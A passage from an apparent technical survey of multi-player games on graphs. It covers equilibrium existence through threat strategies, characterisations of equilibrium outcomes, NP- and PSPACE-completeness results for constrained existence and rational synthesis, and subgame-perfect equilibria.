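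Suppose instead that she has a safety objective, and that ρ first leaves her safe set Sⱼ at step m. If she departs at step m or later, she has already lost. If she departs earlier, v is in Sⱼ. Again v is outside Wⱼ, since otherwise σⱼ would have kept ρ in Sⱼ from then on. The vertex v′ is also outside Wⱼ, since otherwise she could win from v by moving to v′ and staying safe from there. By determinacy the coalition wins from v′, so κⱼ forces the token out of Sⱼ.

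For a safety player, we have to distinguish departures from ρ before she loses from those after, because ρ may enter her winning region Wⱼ only after she has lost. Suppose ρ runs from a vertex s through a forbidden vertex x to a vertex y, where the token stays. Then y belongs to Wⱼ, since a play that starts at y never visits x, but she has already lost any play that reaches y from s through x. This cannot happen to a player who loses with a reachability objective, because no finite part of a play can violate that objective.

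The proof uses determinacy only in the step from "player j cannot win from v′" to "the coalition can". Without it, the coalition might have a reply to each of her continuations but no single threat, like κⱼ, that defeats them all. The theorem can fail without determinacy, since an undetermined game between two opposed players has no pure equilibrium from some vertices.

### An example with three players

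Player 1 owns the starting vertex a and can move to b or c. Player 2 owns b and can move to d or w. Player 3 owns c and can move to u or w. The vertices d, u and w have only self-loops, so the players have no more choices after two moves. Player 1 wants to reach w, Player 2 wants to reach u or w, and Player 3 wants to avoid w.

| Player | Objective | Winning region | Her or his winning strategy | Strategy of the others outside the region |
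|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Reach({w}) | {w} | no choice to make | from b to d, from c to u |
| Player 2 | Reach({u, w}) | {a, b, c, u, w} | from b to w | no choice to make |
| Player 3 | Safe(V∖{w}) | {c, d, u} | from c to u | from a to b, from b to w |

Player 1 cannot force the token to w from a, because Player 2 can move from b to d and Player 3 can move from c to u. Player 2 wins from c because both moves there lead into his target, and from b because he can move to w. He therefore wins from a too, since both of its successors are in his winning region. Player 3 wins from c by moving to u. She cannot win from a or b, because the coalition can take the token from either vertex to w without passing through c.

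Inside their regions, Player 2 moves from b to w and Player 3 moves from c to u. Player 1 is outside her region at a, so she can pick either move. Suppose she picks c. The agreed play is then a, c, u, u, …, which Players 2 and 3 win and Player 1 loses.

These fixed moves alone do not form an equilibrium, because if Player 1 moved to b instead, Player 2 would move to w and Player 1 would win. The threat strategies prevent this. Since b lies outside W₁, the coalition wins from b in Player 1's coalition game, and its strategy there is for Player 2 to move to d. Player 1 therefore loses even if she departs. The equilibrium consists of the moves from a to c, from b to d and from c to u, although Player 2 would also lose if he had to carry out his threat.

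If Player 1 picks b at the start, the construction gives a different equilibrium. The agreed play is a, b, w, w, …, which Players 1 and 2 win. Player 3 loses and cannot change the outcome, because the token never reaches her vertex.

### Why players must see every move and need not randomise

A threat deters a player only if the others notice that she has deviated and know whom to punish. Both hold in a turn-based game, because everybody sees where the token goes and the vertex at which it leaves the agreed play has exactly one owner. The others may not be able to respond at once, since player j may also own v′ and make many more moves before anybody else has a turn, but κⱼ wins from v′ against all of these continuations.

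If players move at the same time, the others may see that the token went to the wrong vertex without being able to tell which of two players caused it. The claim that a departure cannot lead into Wⱼ may also fail. In a turn-based game, player j alone decides where the token goes from v. If the others choose at the same time as she does, they are still making their agreed moves when she departs, and these may not be the moves that would stop her.

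*Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) deals with this difficulty in games where an auction before each move decides who moves the token. Each player has a budget of whole coins, and the highest bidder pays the bid to the other players. Avni and Murra prove that the coalition games are determined if a fixed order of the players at each vertex settles ties, and they use the coalition strategies as threats. A player outside her region must still make the highest bid that would leave her in a winning position if she won the auction, rather than bid as she likes. If she is outbid, bidding more would not have helped, because winning the auction with a higher bid would have left her unable to win from the next position.

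One reason pure strategies matter is that the other players can recognise a departure from them immediately, as Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997) emphasise in *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes*. If a player has agreed to toss a coin, a single move does not show whether she tossed it. Thuijsman and Raghavan meet this problem in two-player games with simultaneous moves, where in each state one player alone controls which state comes next. One of the players may have to randomise, so the opponent compares the frequencies of her moves with the agreed probabilities over a long time. This detects cheating with high probability but not with certainty, and the result is only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε. It helps that the payoffs in these games are long-run averages, which a temporary gain does not change, whereas a player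 in a reachability game might need only one undetected move to win.

The other reason is that the coalition consists of several players. If its strategy is pure, each member can follow the part for her own vertices, and together they play exactly κⱼ without further communication. If the strategy is mixed, the members may have to coordinate their random choices.

Thuijsman and Raghavan show what can go wrong with a game in which three players move once, simultaneously. Player 1 can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 1/2, but the other two cannot hold her below 3/4. For example, these values arise when Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and Player 3 chooses Near or Far. Player 1 gets 0 for (Top, Left, Near) and (Bottom, Right, Far), and 1 for every other combination.

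If Player 1 tosses a fair coin, she gets 0 with probability at most 1/2, so her expected payoff is at least 1/2. If her opponents could toss a shared coin to choose between Left–Near and Right–Far, they would hold her to exactly 1/2. If they instead randomise independently, choosing Left with probability x and Near with probability y, her expected payoff is 1 − xy from Top and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) from Bottom. The product of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y) is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is at most 1/4. One of her two choices therefore always gives her an expected payoff of at least 3/4, and her opponents can hold her to exactly 3/4 by choosing x = y = 1/2.

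The gap between 1/2 and 3/4 would break the equilibrium proof. A player might follow her best strategy against the coalition, get 1/2 in the agreed play, and then do better by deviating, because the others cannot hold her below 3/4. In turn-based games, the coalition has a pure optimal strategy, so there is no gap.

### From repeated games to games on graphs

Game theorists had used such threats long before in the study of repeated games, in which the same players play the same game round after round. The best-known result, the folk theorem, states roughly that the players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on her. If a player deviates, the others force that lowest payoff on her from then on.

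Thuijsman and Raghavan applied the idea to games with states, chance moves and long-run average rewards. They proved that such a game has a pure equilibrium for any number of players if only one player has a choice in each state. For each player i, they consider the two-player game in which she maximises her reward and all the others minimise it. Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman had shown in 1969 that both sides of such a game have optimal strategies that are pure and depend only on the current state. In the equilibrium, every player follows her optimal strategy until someone deviates, and the others then punish that player forever.

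Their proof contains a numerical version of the step that keeps departures out of Wⱼ. Suppose that player i departs in a state s. Her value in the next state, averaged over the possible results of the chance move, is never higher than her value in s, because otherwise her value in s would have been higher. The punishment then holds her to her value in the state she reaches, so she cannot expect to gain by departing.

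Ummels credits Chatterjee and colleagues with proving that games without chance have an equilibrium whenever the objectives are ω-regular, and with giving an algorithm that computes one. An objective is ω-regular if a finite automaton on infinite sequences can check it. Paul and Simon (2009) report in *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games* that the 2004 work by Chatterjee and colleagues also covers all Borel objectives. They describe the threat as ensuring that a player who deviates will get only what she can guarantee on her own. They also cite later work showing that the crucial requirement is determinacy of the underlying two-player games.

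With a Borel objective, whether a player can force a win may depend on the whole history and not only on the current vertex, so the proof needs sets of histories in place of the regions Wᵢ. A history h is winning for player j if she has a strategy after h that makes the whole play, including h, satisfy Ωⱼ whatever the others do. On the agreed play, each player moves as she likes until the history is winning for her, then picks a strategy that wins from there and keeps to it. If she kept switching between winning strategies, she might never win. In a reachability game, for example, she could circle forever next to her target.

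It follows that no history along the agreed play is winning for a player who loses that play. If she deviates after a history h by moving to v′, then hv′ is not winning for her either, since otherwise h would have been. The game from hv′ has a Borel objective, so by Martin's theorem it is determined and the coalition has a strategy that defeats her. This argument covers reachability and safety objectives. Safety players who have already lost need no separate treatment, because a history that has left a player's safe set is never winning for her.

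### Costs instead of wins and losses

The same construction works for many games in which players try to minimise a cost. Brihaye and colleagues require that each coalition game is determined and that both sides have optimal strategies. They also require that if a play continues with ρ′ after a history h, a player's total cost is a + b · Cost(ρ′), where a and b ≥ 0 depend only on h.

Suppose that player j departs from the agreed play at a vertex v, and let Val(v) be the lowest cost she can guarantee herself in her coalition game from v. She followed an optimal strategy on the agreed play, so her cost there was at most a + b · Val(v). After she departs, the coalition keeps her cost at or above a + b · Val(v), so departing never lowers it.

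Reachability and safety objectives fit this pattern if a win costs 0 and a loss costs 1. While a player's outcome is undecided, a = 0 and b = 1. Once she has won or lost, b = 0 and a is her final cost, so later moves don't affect it.

In one example with four vertices, Player 1 owns A, C and D, and Player 2 owns B. The edge prices are as follows.

| Edge | Price |
|---|---|
| A to B | 1 |
| A to D | 2 |
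| D to B | 3 |
| B to A | 1 |
| B to C | 1 |
| C to B | 3 |

The token starts at A. Player 1 wants to reach C at the lowest possible price, and Player 2 wants a low long-run average price per move.

In Player 1's coalition game, Player 2 always moves from B back to A, so Player 1 never reaches C. All her strategies from A are equally bad and therefore optimal. In Player 2's coalition game, he can guarantee an average of 2 by always moving from B to C, since the cycle between B and C costs 4 for two moves. He cannot do better, because Player 1 can always move from A to D, and the cycle from B through A and D costs 6 for three moves.

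The equilibrium now depends on which optimal strategy Player 1 uses. If she moves from A to B, the agreed play is A, B, C, B, C, …, so her cost is 2 and Player 2's average cost is 2. He could lower his average to 1 by moving back and forth between A and B, but if he returns to A, she punishes him by going to D. If she instead moves from A to D, the agreed play is A, D, B, C, B, C, …, and her cost is 6. This is also an equilibrium. If she takes the direct route to B, Player 2 treats this as a departure from the agreed play and never lets her reach C.

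*Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) reduces games with ranked outcomes to win-or-lose games. For each player, it defines a threshold game, which she wins by getting a better outcome than the agreed play gives her. If she follows a suitable optimal strategy on the agreed play, she has no winning strategy in her threshold game from any point along it. Since these games are determined, the other players have a strategy that stops her from doing better, and they use it if she deviates from the agreed play.

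Equilibria can also be found without such threats. Paul and Simon study players who rank the sets of vertices that the token might visit infinitely often. They record the order in which the token last visited each vertex, unfold the graph into a tree, and end each branch when a record repeats. They then solve this finite tree by backward induction and translate the result into strategies for the original game. With m vertices there can be as many as (m + 1)! records, so the tree can be very large even for small arenas.

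### No guarantee that anyone wins

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone wins. In the signing game, where each player needs the other's signature, the winning regions are {s} for Adélaïde and {b, s} for Barthélémy. The starting vertex a lies in neither region, so Adélaïde can pick any move there. If she signs, the construction gives the equilibrium in which both win. If she refuses, it gives the equilibrium in which both refuse and lose.

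There are even more equilibria in the game where two players pass the token back and forth because leaving the cycle would let the opponent win. Each player's winning region contains only her own target. From the cycle, the token can circle forever, reach Player 1's target or reach Player 2's target, and each of these outcomes occurs in some equilibrium. A player who lets her opponent win by leaving the cycle has no reason to stay, because she would not win by staying either.

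Only a player whose region contains the starting vertex can be sure of winning. She wins in every equilibrium, since otherwise she could gain by switching to σᵢ. In the three-player example, Player 2 is such a player, while Players 1 and 3 each win in one of the two equilibria and lose in the other. Ummels argues that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is often not enough in applications, and asks whether there is one in which particular players win.

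## Which outcomes can an equilibrium have, and how hard is it to find a good one?

The outcome of a pure strategy profile is the play it produces. In a game with reachability and safety objectives, a play is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when no losing player could have forced a win at any point along it. We can therefore find an equilibrium in which particular players win by searching for a path in a graph. Deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete for both kinds of objective.

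### Which plays are equilibrium outcomes

As before, let Wⱼ be player j's winning region in her coalition game. A play ρ is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium from its first vertex if and only if the following holds for every player j who loses ρ:

- If her objective is Reach(Tⱼ), then ρ never visits Wⱼ.
- If her objective is Safe(Sⱼ), then ρ does not visit Wⱼ before it leaves Sⱼ for the first time.

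Suppose first that the condition fails for a loser j. Then ρ visits a vertex v in Wⱼ and, if she has a safety objective, does so before leaving her safe set. She can keep to her strategy until the token reaches v and then switch to one that wins from v whatever the others do. With a reachability objective, she then reaches her target. With a safety objective, the token has stayed in her safe set up to v and never leaves it afterwards. Since she wins by changing only her own strategy, no profile with outcome ρ is an equilibrium.

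Suppose the condition holds for every loser, and the players agree on ρ and use the threat strategies from the previous section. The proof that no loser gains by departing needed only one fact about the agreed play, namely that a loser who departs before her loss is final does so from a vertex outside her winning region. The condition guarantees this, so the threat strategies form an equilibrium.

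*The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) states this result for games in which all players have reachability objectives or all have safety objectives. The proof treats each loser separately, so it also covers games that mix the two.

For each losing player j, *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2019) checks only the vertices that j owns. This is enough because, if the token is in Wⱼ at another player's vertex and j has not yet reached her target, every move stays in Wⱼ. The token must therefore reach either one of j's own vertices in Wⱼ or her target.

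In the three-player example, the winning regions are W₁ = {w}, W₂ = {a, b, c, u, w} and W₃ = {c, d, u}. Four plays start from a.

| Play | Losers | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, w, w, … | Player 3 | Yes: the token does not visit W₃ before it reaches w |
| a, c, u, u, … | Player 1 | Yes: the token never visits W₁ |
| a, b, d, d, … | Players 1 and 2 | No: Player 2 would move from b to w |
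| a, c, w, w, … | Player 3 | No: Player 3 would move from c to u |

The first and last plays have the same winners, but only the first is an equilibrium outcome, because the last passes through c, where Player 3 can deviate and win.

### Good and bad equilibria

Every turn-based game with these objectives has an equilibrium. But as the signing game showed, the same game can have one equilibrium in which everyone loses and another in which everyone wins. The more useful question is therefore whether, given a starting vertex and a set of players, there is an equilibrium in which all of those players win. This is called the constrained existence problem. Some versions also specify players who must lose.

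If every player wins a play, that play is an equilibrium outcome, because no player can gain by deviating. So in a reachability game where every vertex is reachable from every other, some equilibrium lets every player with a non-empty target win, since the token can visit the targets one after another.

In other arenas, the players may be unable to agree on a play that would be better for several of them. Brihaye and colleagues give a three-player example. The token first moves from v₀ to v₁ or v₂, and it does not matter who chooses. From v₁, Player 2 can move to v₃ or v₄. From v₂, Player 3 can move to v₅ or v₆. The token then stays where it is. The targets are {v₄, v₅} for Player 1, {v₃, v₅} for Player 2 and {v₄, v₆} for Player 3.

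Two players win if the token ends at v₄ or v₅, but Player 2 loses at v₄ and would move to v₃ instead. Similarly, Player 3 loses at v₅ and would move to v₆ instead. Every equilibrium therefore has exactly one winner, who is never Player 1.

A play is Pareto-optimal if no other play is won by the same players and at least one more. The example has no equilibrium with a Pareto-optimal outcome. With two players and reachability objectives, such an equilibrium always exists. This is clear if both players can win the same play, or if neither target is reachable. Otherwise, the players can move the token towards a reachable target until it enters one player's winning region, and that player then wins from there. The play never visits the other player's winning region, because otherwise both players could win the same play.

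This is no longer true when players also care how long they take to reach their targets. In another example by Brihaye and colleagues, Player 2 owns v₀, from which the token can go to v₂ in one step or to v₁ in three. Player 1 owns v₂, from which the token can go to v₃ in one step or to v₄ in two. From v₁ and v₃, the token returns to v₀ in one step. Player 1 wants to reach v₃ or v₄ as soon as possible, and Player 2 wants to reach v₁ or v₄ as soon as possible.

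If the token goes from v₀ through v₂ to v₄, both players finish in three steps. This is not an equilibrium outcome, because Player 1 can move from v₂ to v₃ instead and finish in two. Player 2 would then need six steps, so he goes to v₁ first and finishes in three. The token then returns to v₀ and goes through v₂ to v₃, and Player 1 finishes after six steps. This play is an equilibrium outcome, although Player 1 would finish three steps sooner, and Player 2 no later, if both went to v₄.

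The characterisation also holds with numbers of steps in place of regions. From each of a player's vertices visited before her target, the play must reach the target within the number of steps she could guarantee against the coalition. At v₂, Player 1 can guarantee reaching her target in one step, but the route to v₄ takes two, so it fails this condition.

### Searching for a path

Suppose that a set A of players has to win. The following procedure decides whether an equilibrium allows this.

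1. Guess the set of winners, which must include A. All other players are losers.
2. Compute the winning region of each loser with the attractor construction.
3. Delete the region of every loser who has a reachability objective. Also delete every vertex outside the safe set of a winner who has a safety objective.
4. In the remaining graph, look for an infinite path from the starting vertex that visits the target of every winner with a reachability objective. For each loser j with a safety objective, the path must also stay out of Wⱼ until it has left Sⱼ.

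Any path found in this way is an equilibrium outcome. A player with a safety objective who was guessed to lose may in fact win, but this matters only if the problem requires her to lose. Conversely, if there is an equilibrium in which A wins, the procedure finds a path when it guesses that equilibrium's winners.

In the three-player example, suppose Player 1 must win. If we guess that Player 2 also wins, only Player 3 loses, and the path must reach w without first visiting c, d or u. The path a, b, w satisfies this condition.

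The search has to track which winners have already reached their targets and which safety players have already lost. With n players there are at most 2ⁿ such combinations, so the search graph has at most |V| · 2ⁿ nodes. For any fixed n, the search takes polynomial time.

If the number of players is part of the input, 2ⁿ may be too large, but the path can still be kept short, because we can cut out any cycle during which no player's outcome becomes settled. Brihaye and colleagues show that for reachability objectives it is enough to consider paths with a finite beginning and a repeated loop whose combined length is at most (n + 1) · |V|. Condurache and colleagues prove a similar polynomial bound for safety objectives.

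Checking that a given path meets the conditions takes polynomial time, so the constrained existence problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

### Why the path is hard to find

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves such a problem. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes every clause in a given list true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

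*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) turns 3-SAT into a reachability game. One player, A, chooses the truth values. For each variable xᵢ, she owns a vertex pᵢ, from which she can move to a vertex labelled xᵢ or one labelled ¬xᵢ. Both lead to pᵢ₊₁, and after the last variable the token enters a loop. Each clause is also a player, who owns no vertices and whose target is the set of vertices for the clause's three literals. We can give A the target {p₁}, so that she wins at once and is indifferent to what follows.

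Take the clauses

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃),  (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃),  (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

If A moves through x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃, the token visits a literal from each clause, so all three clause players win. If A moves through ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃, the third clause player loses, because the token never visits her target {x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃}.

A's route assigns truth values to the variables, and a clause player wins exactly when these values make her clause true. If the formula is satisfiable, A can follow a route on which everybody wins, and any such route is an equilibrium outcome. Conversely, an equilibrium in which all clause players win gives truth values that satisfy the formula. A fast algorithm for constrained existence would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

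Every play of this game is an equilibrium outcome, because the clause players cannot move and A has already won. The only difficulty is choosing one of the 2ᵏ routes through the k variables. The attractors needed for the threats are easy to compute in any game.

For safety objectives, Bouyer and colleagues use the same arena and give each clause player the objective of avoiding the literals of her clause. The formula is satisfiable exactly when there is an equilibrium in which all clause players lose.

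Condurache and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even if the only requirement is that one player with a safety objective wins. After the last variable, the token in their game passes through one vertex for each clause. The clause player who owns the vertex can let the token continue or send it to an escape vertex, where it stays. Player A must avoid the escape vertex. If no clause player sends the token there, it ends at a vertex that all clause players must avoid.

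A clause player who has not yet lost when the token reaches her vertex can still win by escaping, so the vertex is in her winning region. Hence A can win in an equilibrium only if the route has already visited a literal from every clause. Every clause player has then already lost, so she gains nothing by escaping and lets the token pass. Brihaye and colleagues use the same design for reachability, with the escape vertex as an additional target for the clause players and the final vertex as A's target.

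These results show that constrained existence is NP-complete for both reachability and safety. Bouyer and colleagues prove this for games with simultaneous moves. Their result carries over to turn-based games because these are a special case and the game in their 3-SAT reduction is turn-based. Condurache and colleagues prove it for turn-based games directly. Brihaye and colleagues, who credit Condurache and colleagues with the result for reachability, extend it to games in which each player must reach her target within a given number of steps, and also show that deciding whether at least k players can win in an equilibrium is NP-complete. Deciding whether an equilibrium with a Pareto-optimal outcome exists is NP-hard, but may not be in NP.

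### Why Büchi objectives are easier

Ummels showed that the constrained existence problem takes only polynomial time in turn-based games with Büchi objectives, which require infinitely many visits to a target set. A play is again an equilibrium outcome exactly when it never visits the winning region of a player who loses, but here the winners depend only on the vertices that the play visits infinitely often.

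The algorithm by Bouyer and colleagues, which also handles simultaneous moves, looks for a good set of vertices for the token to keep visiting forever. For turn-based games it works roughly as follows. Take a part K of the arena in which every vertex can be reached from every other without leaving K. If the token keeps running through all of K, every player with a target vertex in K wins, and no other player can win on a play that stays in K forever. So if K contains vertices from the winning region of a player who still loses, an equilibrium play cannot visit them, and the algorithm deletes them. It then splits the rest into smaller connected parts and repeats the process on each.

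A player who loses in K also loses in every smaller part, so the algorithm never has to restore a deleted vertex. At the end, it checks whether all the required players win in one of the surviving parts and whether a path reaches that part without passing through a loser's region.

The 3-SAT construction does not work for Büchi objectives, because only the final loop would count. With reachability objectives, moving through x₁ rules out ¬x₁ for good, and this choice decides who wins. For co-Büchi objectives, which allow only finitely many visits to a given set, the problem is again NP-complete.

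### Games with chance moves

If some vertices choose the next move at random, no algorithm can decide for every game whether a given player wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) prove this in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*. The problem remains undecidable if the players may use only pure strategies. It is in NP if they may use only positional strategies, and it can be solved in polynomial space if they may use any memoryless strategy, but no others.

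Later work makes the problem easier by changing the definition of an equilibrium. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) considers memoryless strategies in reachability games and allows a player to gain up to a small amount ε by deviating. The corresponding decision problem is NP-hard and can be solved in nondeterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle. Its exact complexity is open. If some games need doubly exponentially small probabilities, that would suggest the problem is harder than NP.

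Brice studies players who judge a random outcome only by the worst payoff that can occur (pessimists) or only by the best (optimists). Constrained existence is then NP-complete, even if all players are pessimists and no payoff is negative. If all players are optimists, it can be solved in polynomial time.

### Rational synthesis

Classical controller synthesis treats the environment of a system as an enemy. Rational synthesis instead assumes that the environment consists of players with their own objectives, who respond to the system's strategy with an equilibrium among themselves. Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced the first version in 2010, and Kupferman, Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi later introduced a second.

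Call the system Player 0. A profile is a 0-fixed equilibrium if none of the other players can gain by changing her strategy alone. Player 0 does not have to be satisfied, since the designer has fixed her strategy. The two versions of the problem differ in how much the environment helps:

- In cooperative synthesis, we look for a 0-fixed equilibrium in which Player 0 wins, and the environment agrees to follow it.
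- In non-cooperative synthesis, we look for a strategy of Player 0 with which she wins in every 0-fixed equilibrium that contains it.

Cooperative synthesis is the constrained existence problem in which only Player 0 is required to win. A 0-fixed equilibrium in which she wins is also an ordinary equilibrium, because she has no reason to deviate.

Condurache and colleagues illustrate the difference with three vertices in a row. The environment player owns vertex 1 and can stay there or move to vertex 2. The system owns vertex 2 and can stay there or move to vertex 3, where the play stays forever. The system wants to reach vertex 2, and the environment player wants to reach vertex 3.

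If the system plans to stay at vertex 2 forever, the environment player can never win, so she may either move to vertex 2 or stay at vertex 1. The system wins if she moves and loses if she stays, so this strategy solves only the cooperative problem. If the system instead plans to move on to vertex 3, the environment player wins only by moving to vertex 2. She therefore does so in every equilibrium, and the strategy solves the non-cooperative problem. The system already wins by reaching vertex 2, but its later move gives the environment player a reason to go there.

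The example shows that we cannot solve the non-cooperative problem as a two-player game in which the system tries to win every play that satisfies the characterisation of equilibrium outcomes. The environment player's winning region is {3}, because in her coalition game the system would refuse to move on from vertex 2. Staying at vertex 1 forever avoids this region, so it satisfies the characterisation. But once the system has committed to moving on from vertex 2, the environment player can win from vertex 1, so staying there is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

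The regions therefore depend on the strategy we are looking for. A strategy of the system solves the problem if, in every play that follows it, either the system wins or some environment player who loses could at some moment have forced a win, given the system's strategy. Condurache and colleagues check this with an automaton that reads the system's strategy as an infinite tree and guesses these moments. For reachability and safety objectives, the check needs only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

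It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be larger than NP. The proof uses formulas in which some variables are existential ("there is a value") and others universal ("for all values"). The system chooses values for the existential variables, and an environment player B chooses values for the universal ones. Each literal has its own player, who owns the literal's vertex. When the token reaches that vertex, she can let the game continue or end it at a vertex where everyone wins. After the last variable, B picks a clause and the system picks a literal in it. Everyone then wins except the system and that literal's player.

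If the literal is true, the token has passed its player's vertex, where she could have won by ending the game. The play is therefore not an equilibrium outcome, and the system's loss does not count. If the literal is false, its player never had a choice and everyone else in the environment has won, so the play is an equilibrium outcome in which the system loses. The system thus has a solution exactly when it can make every clause true however B chooses, that is, when the formula is true.

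The results of Condurache and colleagues for the simplest objectives, including those they take over from Ummels, are as follows.

| Objectives | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Either version, fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Büchi | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
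| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |

The last column matters in practice because a real system may have only a few components in its environment. *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) shows that the non-cooperative bounds for reachability and safety also hold when players move simultaneously.

The problem becomes much harder with richer objectives. If the players state their objectives in linear temporal logic, a language for specifying how a system should behave over time, both versions are complete for doubly exponential time, as is classical synthesis against a hostile environment. *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* separates how much the game graph, the system's objectives and the environment's objectives each contribute to this complexity. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) studies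 players who want to reach their targets quickly, and defines a rational environment by either Nash equilibria or Pareto-optimality.

A weakness of all these versions is that the environment may settle on a Nash equilibrium that rests on a threat no player would want to carry out. In the non-cooperative problem, the system has to win even then. In *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (2024), Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues exclude such threats by assuming that the environment's strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must remain an equilibrium after every history. For a fixed number of players with reachability objectives, their algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

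## Can the threats behind an equilibrium be made credible?

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a non-credible threat, one that no sensible player would carry out. In the three-player example, the equilibrium with outcome a, c, u, u, … keeps Player 1 away from b because Player 2 would respond by moving to d. But Player 2 loses at d and wins at w, so if the token reached b, he would do better to move to w, and Player 1 would win too.

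The definition of a Nash equilibrium lets the threat through because it tests each player's strategy only from the starting vertex. Player 2 never has to move at b, so a bad plan for b costs him nothing. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must be a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those it never produces. Write σʰ for the part of the profile σ that tells the players what to do after the history h. Then a pure profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every history hv ending at a vertex v, every player i and every strategy τ of hers,

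h · play(v, σʰ₋ᵢ, τ) ∈ Ωᵢ   implies   h · play(v, σʰ) ∈ Ωᵢ.

The history h counts as part of the play, so a player who visited her target during h has won whatever follows.

If a game is over after finitely many moves, we can find these equilibria by working backwards. In the example, Player 2 must move from b to w, since he loses otherwise, and Player 3 must move from c to u for the same reason. Player 1 therefore wins if she moves from a to b and loses if she moves to c. The only subgame-perfect outcome is a, b, w, w, …, which Players 1 and 2 win.

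The same reasoning rules out the equilibrium of the signing game in which both players refuse. Once Adélaïde has signed, Barthélémy wins by signing too, so Adélaïde should sign. But subgame perfection doesn't rule out every equilibrium in which both players lose. In the game where each player can only leave the cycle by making the other win, circling forever is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because neither player ever gains by leaving.

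When two players have exactly opposed objectives, the attractor construction gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each player's strategy wins from every vertex in their region, so if one player's mistake moves the token into the other's region, the other wins from then on. With more players, this construction is not enough, because the members of a coalition have their own objectives, and the strategy κⱼ that defeats player j may require one of them to give up a win.

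### Removing the moves that nobody would make

Infinite plays have no last move to work backwards from. Ummels (2006), in *Rational Behaviour and Strategy Construction in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, nevertheless proved that every turn-based game with ω-regular objectives has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, gives the full construction. For reachability and safety objectives on a finite arena, it works as follows.

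1. Solve the coalition game of every player i on the current arena, which gives Wᵢ, σᵢ and κᵢ as before.
2. At every vertex that player i owns inside Wᵢ, keep the edge that σᵢ uses and delete the others.
3. If this deleted any edges, go back to step 1 with the smaller arena. Otherwise keep the last regions and strategies, and give each player a fixed move at each of her vertices outside her region, chosen from the remaining edges.
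4. The players follow σᵢ and the fixed moves until someone departs from them. If player j does, the others switch to κⱼ. If one of them, say player k, then fails to carry out the punishment, the rest turn against k instead.

The players punish the most recent deviator, rather than the first as in the Nash construction, because the profile must remain stable even after several players have deviated from it.

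In the example, the first round finds the regions we already know. Player 2 owns b, which lies in his region, so we delete the edge from b to d. Player 3 owns c, which lies in hers, so we delete the edge from c to w. In the second round, the token can only go to w from b, so a and b join W₁, and we delete the edge from a to c. The third round deletes nothing, which leaves the path from a through b to w, as before.

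The construction deletes a threat only if the player who carries it out would give up a win by doing so. Suppose we change Player 2's target to {u}. He then loses at b wherever he moves, so b lies outside his winning region and both of its edges survive. The construction deletes Player 3's edge from c to w and nothing after that, so the coalition can still keep Player 1 from winning by moving from b to d. If Player 1's fixed move is from a to c, the outcome a, c, u, u, … is now subgame-perfect, because the threat to move from b to d, which was not credible before, now is.

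### Why no player gains after any history

The proof uses two facts about the deletions. First, player i's winning region never shrinks from one round to the next, because the deletions keep the edges of her winning strategy and can only take options away from her opponents. Second, when the procedure stops, the only edge left at each of her vertices in Wᵢ is the one her winning strategy uses.

Take any history after which player i has neither won nor lost for good, and let v be its last vertex.

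Suppose v is in player i's final region Wᵢ. If everybody follows the profile, the token uses only edges that survived the deletions. Player i therefore makes the moves of her winning strategy, even while punishing another player, so she wins and has no reason to deviate.

Suppose v is outside Wᵢ. If the token later enters Wᵢ while player i's outcome is still open, she wins by following the profile, so we only need to consider a departure at some vertex u outside Wᵢ. All her edges at u survive, since the construction deletes her edges only at vertices in her region, and regions never shrink. Her move therefore leads to a vertex u′ that is also outside Wᵢ, because otherwise she could have won from u. Her coalition game on the reduced arena is determined, so κᵢ wins from u′. She cannot use a deleted edge later, because all her deleted edges start inside Wᵢ, and κᵢ keeps the token out of Wᵢ for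 as long as her outcome is open. She therefore loses and gains nothing by departing.

This answers the objection to ordinary threats. A punisher inside his own winning region wins while he punishes, and one outside it cannot win by refusing to punish, because the others would then punish him.

The Nash theorem needs determinacy only for the coalition games on the original arena, but this proof also needs it for those on every smaller arena that the deletions produce. Attractors solve all of these games. Each round before the last deletes at least one edge, so there are at most m + 1 rounds for an arena with m edges.

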